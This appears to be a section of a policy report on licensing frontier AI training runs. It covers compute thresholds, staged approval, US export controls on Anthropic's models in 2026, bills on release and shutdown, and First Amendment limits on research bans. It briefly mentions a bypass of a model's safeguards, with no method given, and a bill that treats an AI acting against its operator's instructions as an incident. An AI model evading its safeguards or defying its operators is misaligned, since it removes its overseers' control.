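The MIRI draft would cover much ordinary computing. Sixteen H100s fit in two standard servers, which many universities, hospitals and start-ups own. Any organisation that ran Kimi K3 on its own hardware, using the recommended 64 chips, would have to register, even if it never trained anything. Monitoring of training would begin at 10²² FLOP, which costs about $21,000 if an H100 rents for three dollars an hour. Inspectors checking how those chips are used could also see medical records or trade secrets.

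A threshold of 10²⁶ avoids most of this, because it affects so few companies. But international inspection would be intrusive for governments at any threshold. The American and Chinese governments would both have to let foreign or international inspectors into data centres that do classified work.

China also has little reason at present to help track chips. Its government condemned the three American bills as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. It has also been steering Chinese companies towards domestic chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026 while shipments of the H200 stalled.

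Belfield proposes offering access to chips in return for accepting inspection. The offer should still be attractive, given how far Huawei is behind Nvidia. But American law is moving away from this approach. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require officials to certify that each sale leaves the American lead in installed computing power unharmed, and the certification would not cover how safely the buyer trains its models. A Chinese developer that admitted inspectors and followed every safety rule would still be refused Blackwell chips. Congress would have to let officials treat compliance as a reason to grant a licence before China could gain anything by joining a system like Belfield's.

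## Deciding applications and enforcing refusals

Officials can learn from chip records and customer checks that a company is planning a frontier run. Someone must then decide whether to allow the run, and stop it if it is refused. No major government has done this for training. In 2026, however, the United States held back several finished models without a licensing statute, which gives some evidence of how such decisions work.

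### How an application would proceed

Congress would first have to make unlicensed runs illegal, name the office that decides, and list the grounds for refusal. A developer planning to cross the compute threshold would then apply before it started training. Its application would need to cover at least:

- the planned compute, the sites and any cloud providers
- test results from the developer's previous model
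- precautions against theft of the weights
- the tests planned during the run, and the results that would make the developer stop

Officials would check the compute figure against chip bookings and inspect the applicant's security. They could refuse the licence with written reasons, or grant it with conditions, such as a cap on compute or a ban on internal use before testing. During the run, inspectors would compare the chips' running time with the plan.

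Most of the work of deciding an application is ordinary regulation, but judging how dangerous the proposed model would be is much harder. Testers can ask a finished model to break into a computer, try to get past its safeguards, and compare it with models already on sale. Before training, they have nothing to test. Developers can use smaller training runs to forecast fairly well how far a model's prediction errors will fall. They are much worse at forecasting when a particular ability will appear, so the licensing office would be relying on an uncertain forecast made by the applicant.

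The office would also struggle to learn from its mistakes. People may find out if it approves a run that produces a dangerous model, but nobody will know if it refuses a run that would have been harmless, because the model won't exist. Officials who expect blame only for approving dangerous runs have a reason to refuse too often, though companies will be lobbying them to approve.

### Approving a run in stages

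An office could reduce its dependence on forecasts by approving a run in stages. Developers regularly save copies of a model as it trains, and officials could test a copy before allowing the next stage. For example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 32,000 H100s takes 90 days. It passes 10²⁵ FLOP on day 9 and 3 × 10²⁵ on day 27, and the law could require a test at each of these points.

Stopping the chips during each test would be expensive. At three dollars per chip-hour, an idle cluster of this size costs

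32,000 × 24 × $3 ≈ $2.3 million a day,

so two ten-day stops would add $46 million to a run that costs about $210 million. The developer could instead keep training during the tests, provided it didn't pass the next checkpoint without approval. Officials would then have 18 days to test the first copy and 63 to test the second before the chips had to stop.

Tests on early copies of a model understate what the finished model will be able to do, mainly because the copies haven't been through reinforcement learning. Testers would have to give a copy some of that training themselves, and the law should add a checkpoint before the developer's own reinforcement learning begins. A dangerous ability could still appear between checkpoints. Refusing also gets harder over time, because by day 27 the developer has spent $63 million and will fight to finish.

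### Whether an agency has the skill and information

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues ask whether the technology exists to comply with a proposed rule and whether the government could enforce the rule. They see problems for licensing on both counts. It is hard to write a safety standard for a general-purpose model without knowing how people will use it, and agencies lack the expertise needed for supervision. Guha and colleagues found no agency with the position or resources to audit AI systems. Private auditors could help, but someone would have to check that they were independent and accurate.

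Guha and colleagues also warn that a licence may target the wrong thing. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, chatbots gave students advice on how someone might cause a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found much the same advice on Wikipedia, and suggest that controls on laboratories and raw materials might do more good. The comparison is out of date because current models are far more capable than those chatbots, but a licensing office would still have to ask how much a new model adds to what people can already do.

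The number of applications could become a problem too. If Epoch AI's projections hold, developers worldwide will produce an average of more than one model a week above 10²⁶ FLOP from 2027 to 2029. An American office would see only some of them, but each might need weeks of testing. Guha and colleagues advise against creating a new super-agency and would start with reports of AI incidents and better oversight of private auditors. That would build expertise, but it would not stop a training run in the meantime.

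### Powers the US government already has

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that the government could not create a complete AI licensing system without a new statute, but that several existing powers could support part of one.

| Existing power | Possible use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Allocating chips only to developers that meet safety conditions | No administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War |
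| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Demanding information about training runs | Reveals a run but can't forbid it |
| Export controls | Requiring licences for technology that goes abroad or to foreign nationals | Generally exempt published software |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking transactions that involve foreigners | Requires an emergency that comes largely from abroad |
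| Federal contract conditions | Requiring contractors to follow safety rules | Companies can turn down the contracts |
| Consumer protection law | Suing over unfair or deceptive practices, then settling for audits or deletion of a model | Works case by case, through an agency with little experience of national security |

Title I of the Defense Production Act comes closest to giving the government power over training itself. The memorandum suggests that officials could, in theory, also order a developer to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. It describes this use as unlikely and as an unprecedentedly aggressive reading of the law. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used Title I to get masks and ventilators made, not to stop anyone from making something. The Act also needs periodic renewal, and the term in force when the memorandum appeared ran to September 2025.

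Export control law lets the Commerce Department act more quickly by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once and without public consultation. Commerce sent one to Nvidia in August 2022 to restrict chip sales to China and Russia, and sent one to Anthropic in June 2026.

### The June order and the controls on Anthropic

The American government's worry about AI in 2026 was hacking. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with striking cybersecurity abilities. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* recalls that some officials even spoke of an "FDA for AI".

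President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), called for a voluntary system. It directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing such a model with other trusted partners. A draft had proposed 90 days, but companies objected that this would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

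The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing because it limits only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers.

Commerce used one of those powers ten days later, in a letter to Anthropic on 12 June. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

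The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's case as described by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. He said that a trusted partner had shown a way past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the weakness or to withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The government published no test results, so outsiders couldn't tell who was right.

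The legal basis was doubtful as well. Customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, and Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defence, that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation. It finds this weak because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though people can reverse-engineer it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June.

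On 26 June, Commerce exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then the controls had lasted 18 days and Anthropic had added cybersecurity safeguards.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI held the model back without a legal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

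OpenAI complied on 26 June. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) said only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, but *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had to clear each customer first. OpenAI also said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

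The Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) then reported that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official denied it, saying "No such permission is required or granted". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but didn't say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*).

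The official's denial is correct about the law. But two weeks before the request, the government had forced OpenAI's main rival to switch off its best models, so OpenAI had good reason to think refusing would be risky.

### The unpublished framework and the September accord

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but kept it private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Sources told Axios that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but not open-weight models. A month later companies still lacked a clear definition of a frontier model. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling developers they would know one when they were making it. On 9 September, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's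 *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to publish the framework.

On 29 September several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports the deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord covers company procedures and does not create a licence to train.

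### Why these powers would not stop a training run

The summer's events show that the American government can hold back releases by a few domestic companies without a licensing statute, but not that it could stop those companies from training. Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 already existed, so officials had something to test and a launch to delay. The companies wanted to sell to the public, and each week of delay cost them money. A developer that wants a model only for its own research has no launch to delay and needn't tell anyone about the training run.

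Export law is also poorly suited to regulating training. A company that trains a model in Texas with American staff exports nothing. If a company has foreign employees, the Commerce Department could disrupt training by barring them from the technology, as it did at first with Anthropic. Rozenshtein warns that such a rule could keep out the researchers needed to fix a model's problems and make it hard for American companies to attract foreign talent. The rule would stop a training run only if the remaining staff couldn't continue it without their foreign colleagues.

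The government also did not test its powers against an unwilling developer for long. Anthropic called the order a mistake but obeyed it within hours, and OpenAI never refused. The process did not cover foreign developers or anyone downloading open-weight models.

### Bills on release and shutdown

Members of Congress have proposed turning parts of this improvised system into law. King & Spalding describe one bill, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, S. 5061. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises Reuters reporting on a draft by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The text of that draft was still unpublished in September. Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create emergency powers over models already in use.

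| | S. 5061 | Senate draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials act | At least 21 days before release | Before release | After an incident |
| What they could do | Test the model and give advice | Block the release | Order a shutdown or lesser restrictions |
| What it covers | Models whose abilities pose serious risks | The most capable models | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, if the operator earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year |
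| How a company could object | No process for disputes over test results | Federal court | Petition to the department, then an appeals court |
| Fine | At least $100,000 a day | Unknown | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order |

Only the Senate draft would require approval before a model is released. S. 5061 would make the NSA's access compulsory, but a company could still release the model against the agency's advice. The bill's minimum fine for denying access is $100,000, less than half a per cent of the $27 million that a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in each day.

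The AI Kill Switch Act has stronger penalties and vaguer triggers. An "incident" includes a system causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but also a system acting against its operator's instructions in a "high-stakes context", a phrase officials could read very broadly. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Department of Homeland Security to reconsider an order, and would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically.

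None of the three would require permission to train, unlike the charter in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't cover a developer that kept its model to itself, because it applies only to companies that offer a system to others. At three dollars per H100-hour, its $100 million threshold corresponds to about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly half the usual American compute threshold. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million will buy more operations, so dangerous models could fall below the threshold unless officials update the definition each year, as the bill requires.

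### Penalties for training without a licence

A training licence would need its own penalties. If a developer expects to gain G from an illegal run and has a probability p of being caught, a fine deters it only if the fine is larger than

G ÷ p.

If a developer expected to gain $1 billion by training without a license and had an even chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion to deter it. A start-up might go bankrupt before paying that much, so the law would also need criminal penalties for managers and a power to order cloud companies to cut off the developer's access to chips.

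Officials who catch a run partway through also have to deal with the unfinished model. Lieu's bill would make companies preserve the weights after a shutdown order, which would help investigators. After an illegal run, the government would probably want to seal the weights, keep one guarded copy as evidence and search for any others, though it could never be sure of finding them all.

### Capture and concentration

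Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that the government could enforce a licence, and they also argued that enforcing one would leave a few companies in control of the leading models. Many products would depend on those models, so one flaw could affect all the products at once. Fewer and richer companies would also have more influence over the rules. Guha and colleagues likewise warn that some AI regulations, even those with a legitimate purpose, could strengthen powerful incumbents and reduce competition.

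The events of 2026 give this objection some support. The large companies at the White House meeting agreed to a framework that much of the industry couldn't read, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Leading developers have also proposed an industry-run regulator modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, and a King & Spalding note reports that the Treasury secretary has discussed the idea with them. Such a regulator could hire better engineers than a government office can, but its members would write the entry conditions for their own competitors.

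The objection is weaker if the threshold is high. If an application cost $10 million, it would add only about 5 per cent to the chip rent for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The danger grows if officials can limit the number of licences or add conditions that only the biggest companies can meet. A statute should therefore require the office to license every applicant that meets the published conditions, and forbid its staff to take jobs with licence holders for some years after they leave.

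### Secrecy and political abuse

Officials who can refuse applications can also use refusals to punish. In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them, but he objects that outsiders could not check. Under secret rules, he writes, a president could give his own party's national committee early access before an election and deny it to the other party's. The president could also hold back one company's model while clearing a model from a competitor in which his family had invested.

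Anthropic's history with the government illustrates the worry. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the June letter as the preclearance regime that the executive order disclaimed, imposed without published criteria. The administration's defenders can answer that it also asked OpenAI to accept limits, and that it lifted the controls on Anthropic in under three weeks. That is some evidence against a pure vendetta, but the government never had to explain why it gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request.

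Most of the critics want a better process, and many accept that government may sometimes need to block a model. Anthropic itself supports letting government stop unsafe deployments under a statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner proposes that any restriction be temporary, public and open to challenge in court, possibly with a congressional override. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) leaves it to Congress to consider whether voluntary testing is enough.

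A training licence would need most of these safeguards, but a temporary refusal makes less sense when the danger is permanent. The office could instead be required to justify each refusal again after, say, six months, when it may have better evidence. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed office will let dangerous runs through, and if it counts as refusal, officials can block a company by ignoring its application. Letting the applicant ask a court to order a decision avoids both problems.

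Courts can do little, however, if the standard is secret, as it is under the June order. Congress could require the office to publish the abilities it tests for and the level that leads to refusal, while keeping the test questions classified so that developers can't train their models to pass. A judge with a security clearance could then check whether the test results supported the decision.

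## Restricting the knowledge itself

Better methods weaken every control on chips, buildings and models because they keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. A government might therefore try to slow the spread of know-how too. It can't recall methods that are already public, such as the architecture of Kimi K3, so it could restrict only new ones. It could ban publishing them, ban the research that produces them, or ask laboratories to keep them secret.

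The United States has tried several times to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading, with poor results once anyone outside the government had the information.

### Nuclear secrets and patents

The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out independently. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, found only one case in which a court had directly considered the rule, *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works by Howard Morland, who had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews.

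The government sued, and a federal judge blocked the article. He reasoned that free speech could not protect information destructive enough to end free speech. About six months later a small newspaper, the Press Connection, published a letter containing much the same information. The government dropped its case, the magazine printed the article, and no higher court ruled on the ban.

Nuclear secrecy has worked better among people who accept it as a condition of their jobs. Mark and Scher point out that no non-state group is publicly known to have a nuclear weapon, and suggest that secrecy may have helped indirectly. The scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium is a more likely explanation, since the young physicists at Livermore designed a credible bomb from public sources.

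The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office order an inventor not to publish an invention when a defence agency objects to the patent application. An order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it. Several thousand are in force at any time. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, received an order for a cipher device, but the government withdrew it within months, after he and his university protested.

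*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the Act as a precedent for reviewing AI papers before publication. But the Act affects only inventors who want a patent, so the patent office has no chance to intervene when a laboratory keeps a training method as a trade secret or posts it online the day it works.

### Encryption software and gun files

In the early 1990s American export law treated strong encryption as a weapon. The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an export licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995. A district court agreed with him that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court also ruled for him, two to one, largely because officials could refuse a licence without clear standards,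 deadlines or proper review by a judge.

The Ninth Circuit then withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. Mark and Scher therefore treat *Bernstein* as a useful guide that binds no other court.

The State Department applied the same export rules to the company Defense Distributed in 2013, after it posted files for a plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. People had downloaded the files about 100,000 times before the department ordered the company to take them down. The company sued, and in 2015 a federal court in Texas refused to suspend the rules while the case continued. An appeals court upheld that decision without deciding whether the files were speech. The first Trump administration settled the case in 2018 and agreed to allow publication,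 but a group of states sued and a court in Seattle blocked the settlement. The Commerce Department later took over the rules and now requires a licence to post ready-to-print gun files online. Copies have stayed available on other sites throughout.

Export rules delayed both publishers but couldn't remove copies that other people already had. Open-weight models would be slightly easier to suppress than gun files, because Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes and few websites can host a public download that large. Papers and training code are as small as gun files.

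### When a licence restricts speech

A licence can also restrict speech without stopping publication. *Upsolve v. James* tests whether New York can require one for giving legal advice. Upsolve, a non-profit, wants to train people who aren't lawyers to help New Yorkers fill in a one-page form for answering debt-collection lawsuits. In 70 to 90 per cent of these cases the defendant never appears and loses automatically. New York forbids unlicensed people to advise a particular client, even for free. Upsolve and a Bronx pastor who wanted to volunteer argued that the ban violated their freedom of speech.

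A trial judge agreed in 2022 and barred the state from enforcing the law against them. The Second Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court that covers New York, cancelled his order. It accepted that the law restricted speech, because the volunteers would only be talking. But it found the restriction "content neutral" because New York requires a licence whatever the advice is and whichever side it helps, and anyone may still publish books and guides about the law. A content-neutral rule has to pass intermediate scrutiny, which means it must serve an important public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A rule aimed at particular topics or opinions has to pass strict scrutiny, and few do.

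In March 2026 a different trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, dismissed the suit. Bloomberg Law's *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group’s Free Speech Lawsuit* (2026) reports that he found that the state has a substantial interest in protecting people from incompetent or unethical representation. In the Institute for Justice's *Nonprofit Working to Help New Yorkers Fight Debt Collection Lawsuits* (2026), Upsolve's lawyers object that under his ruling no evidence could ever show that such a law restricts too much speech. Later that month the Supreme Court declined to review the Second Circuit's decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit* (2026).

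Upsolve has appealed the dismissal, and the case is back at the Second Circuit. Shapiro and Burrus say in *Amicus Brief* that the important question is whether the state must produce evidence that the advice harms anyone. The Cato Institute's June brief, *Upsolve v. James*, warns that the Second Circuit's approach threatens free speech far beyond the legal profession.

A day after declining to hear Upsolve's case, the Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), which makes some of these licensing rules harder to defend. The Court ruled 8–1 for a counsellor who challenged Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors. She only talks to her clients, and the Court held that the state could not turn her speech into conduct by calling it treatment. But the Court also observed that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with a professional's qualifications, not her point of view.

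Lower courts disagree about what follows. The therapist Elizabeth Brokamp lost a challenge to New York's licensing rules but won one in Washington, D.C., according to Reason's *Does the First Amendment protect the right to practice therapy* (2026). The D.C. case is now on appeal. In April the Supreme Court left in place rulings that upheld licences for drone mapping and property mapping, according to Suderman (2026).

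A training licence is further from speech than any of these. A developer without one could still write, teach and publish whatever it liked, but it could not perform 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The compute threshold also applies regardless of the content of the model's output. A government would lose that advantage if it made the licence depend on the political opinions in that output, and it might lose it by testing whether the model gives out instructions for biological weapons. Mark and Scher think a court could treat such a test as regulating content. They think it could survive strict scrutiny anyway, because in 2010 the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from teaching even peaceful dispute resolution to terrorist groups.

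| Measure | What a developer could still do | Likely treatment in an American court |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for a large training run | Publish and teach every method | Mostly regulation of conduct, if the conditions ignore what the model says |
| Approval before releasing weights | Publish the methods and use the model internally | Disputed, but defensible with good procedures |
| Ban on publishing a training method | Use the method privately | Presumed unconstitutional |
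| Ban on experiments | Discuss ideas and publish earlier work | Largely untested |

Mark and Scher use "good procedures" to mean clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge, and a requirement that the government justify each refusal. A licensing office that delayed decisions on applications would therefore risk losing in court if the judge decided that weights were speech.

### Whether algorithms and weights are speech

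Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. People write training code, discuss it at conferences and teach it to students, so it communicates ideas. Weights are billions or trillions of numbers that people don't discuss individually. Mark and Scher compare them to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*.

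That comparison is weaker than it looks. Snuffle was in source code, so the judges didn't need to decide about object code. The fact that people can't read weights doesn't settle the matter either, because people can't read the numbers in a music file, yet a ban on protest songs would restrict speech whatever format the songs were in. Some developers also publish weights so that others can study how a model learns, as the K2-Horizon team did with 380 intermediate versions.

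A government has a better argument, which Mark and Scher also make. Since *Bernstein*, courts have often allowed restrictions on software because of what it does, even when they accepted that code can be speech. In 2001, the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. By the same reasoning, officials could restrict a weights file because it helps people break into computers, whatever message it might carry. Still, Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume that courts will give AI models strong protection.

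The argument about algorithms is sounder, and it counts against censoring papers. To block a publication in advance, the government must show that it will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", a standard from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. An article on bomb design comes fairly close to describing the danger itself, but a paper on efficient training is several steps away from any harm, because somebody would have to read it, obtain thousands of chips, train a dangerous model, and then misuse it or lose control of it. The hacking abilities of 2026 models strengthen the government's case, but more against a paper that describes an attack than against one about training.

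### The proposal to ban some AI research

A state could instead ban the experiments behind the papers. Running experiments on chips looks more like conduct than publishing does, although Mark and Scher expect courts to give academic research some protection.

In 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an international agreement that combines such a ban with limits on chips. They argue that if governments restricted only compute, progress would continue through better algorithms and data. Under the draft, governments would prohibit some kinds of AI research and inspectors would monitor others. The ban would mainly cover research likely to make frontier models more capable, but it could also cover the design of better AI chips and methods that would help people evade the agreement, such as training across scattered sites. Companies could keep selling the models they already had.

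Peter Barnett, also at MIRI, supplied the main evidence that chip controls alone would not be enough. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), he examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. The median innovation took around 10²¹ FLOP in total to develop, a hundred-thousandth of the usual American threshold.

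Eight H100s fit in one server. At 40 per cent of full speed, they perform that many operations in

10²¹ ÷ (8 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 310,000 seconds,

or under four days, for about $2,100 in rent. The server draws around 11 kW, so a permit rule that starts at 20 MW would ignore it, as would a cloud company looking for orders of 32,000 chips. Even the draft agreement requires registration only for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

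However, small experiments are often misleading. Scher cites the Google engineers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who say that many ideas that work at small scale fail at a larger one. Gundlach and colleagues also found that some of the most important inventions help much more in large models. Barnett's figures cover the development of a method, and Meta and DeepSeek presumably used more compute to check that it worked in models as large as theirs. Barnett also found that the compute used to develop the most demanding innovations was doubling every year.

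Licensing large runs would therefore make it harder to confirm new ideas, more than to discover them. This would hold back a small group working alone, which might never learn which of its ideas worked. Licensing would have much less effect if the group published everything, because a licensed company could try the best ideas in its next approved run.

### How much a ban would slow progress

Scher informally estimates that a ban would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. He expects the threat of punishment, social stigma and the loss of investment to deter nearly everyone. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

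A cut in research effort doesn't necessarily slow progress by the same proportion. The table below starts from the planning figure of a tenfold efficiency gain each year and shows how long the next tenfold gain would take after a ban. In the middle column, the pace of progress falls in proportion to effort. In the last column, it falls only with the square root of effort, because the remaining researchers duplicate less of each other's work and choose the most promising ideas.

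| Effort remaining | Years to a tenfold gain, proportional | Years to a tenfold gain, square root |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 1 | 1 |
| 10 per cent | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1 per cent | 100 | 10 |

Even 3.2 years would greatly help a licensing office that otherwise had to lower its threshold tenfold every year. But Scher's estimate assumes that people fear punishment. A government would not punish researchers for working on its own secret programme, and it could recruit some of those the ban had put out of work.

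AI models could also replace many of those researchers. Today a secret project needs both chips and rare experts, any of whom might reveal it. Scher warns that once models can do the research, such a project will need only the chips.

### Checking that nobody breaks the ban

Scher lists 28 measures that governments could use to check or support compliance, without deciding exactly what research to prohibit. Some already exist in other fields, while others need years of development.

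| Target | Number of measures | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers | Someone inside has to come forward |
| Known laboratories | 12 | AI that reviews research code and reports only possible violations | Staff may hide code from it or deceive it |
| Known chips | 5 | Inspecting large training runs for new methods | Misses undeclared chips |
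| Spread of models and know-how | 3 | Guarding models that can do AI research | Foreign intelligence services may steal them |

Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Arms control is a less encouraging precedent, because no government has ever used its right under the Chemical Weapons Convention to have inspectors sent to any site in another member country at short notice.

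Inspecting large training runs fits a training licence best. Researchers might develop a forbidden method on eight hidden chips, but they would need a large cluster to get its full value, and officials already watch large clusters. An applicant would submit its training code, and software would compare the code with methods that were public when the ban began. This check could stop forbidden research from improving licensed models even if nobody caught the researchers. It would miss both the research and the resulting model if the developer had a secret data centre large enough for training.

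The rest of the system would be far harder to run than a licensing office, which would deal with only a few companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are tens of thousands of relevant researchers, with a range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is included.

### Costs to safety research and universities

A ban on research that makes models more capable would also cover much safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, made models better behaved and much more useful. Research on how models reason internally could also help people control them or improve them. Scher leaves others to define the boundary, but researchers who could go to prison for crossing it would need to know where it is before starting an experiment. Many would avoid the whole area, including the parts that governments wanted them to study.

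Universities would suffer more than companies, because students and academics need to publish. Scher's measures include registering research plans in advance, reviewing papers before publication, monitoring employees' computers and giving polygraph tests, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. He suggests automating much of the review to protect privacy. He also warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. For instance, an office that approves papers could delay one showing that a licensed model was unsafe.

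A ban would also undermine a licensing system designed to let careful companies keep training better models, since those companies depend on research. A ban makes more sense as part of an international halt. If one country imposed it alone, researchers could move abroad and publish from there.

### Keeping methods secret by choice

Laboratories can hold back their own results without any law, as physicists did before the atomic bomb. In early 1940 Leo Szilard withheld a paper showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists tested graphite too, got the wrong result, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. An official history quoted by Mark and Scher says the German programme might have gone very differently if they had seen the American result. One measurement could matter that much because few groups were working on the problem.

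The falling scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index suggest that AI companies already publish less than they used to. Their reasons are mostly commercial. This probably slows imitators a little, but DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, and the method behind it about four months after OpenAI released o1. Chinese developers still publish detailed reports. Scher points out that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and therefore hard to guard. He thinks public methods might be only several months behind even if the leading companies kept their secrets.

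Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking what companies say about their models. A training licence could reduce this problem by requiring developers to describe their methods confidentially to the licensing office. It could also require them to protect unpublished code from theft, a requirement that is easier to defend in court than an order not to publish.

In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and leave any further research to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised by Digg. The companies' models had found weaknesses in cryptography, which the companies had reported to the government and say pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies announced no pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, but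 said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

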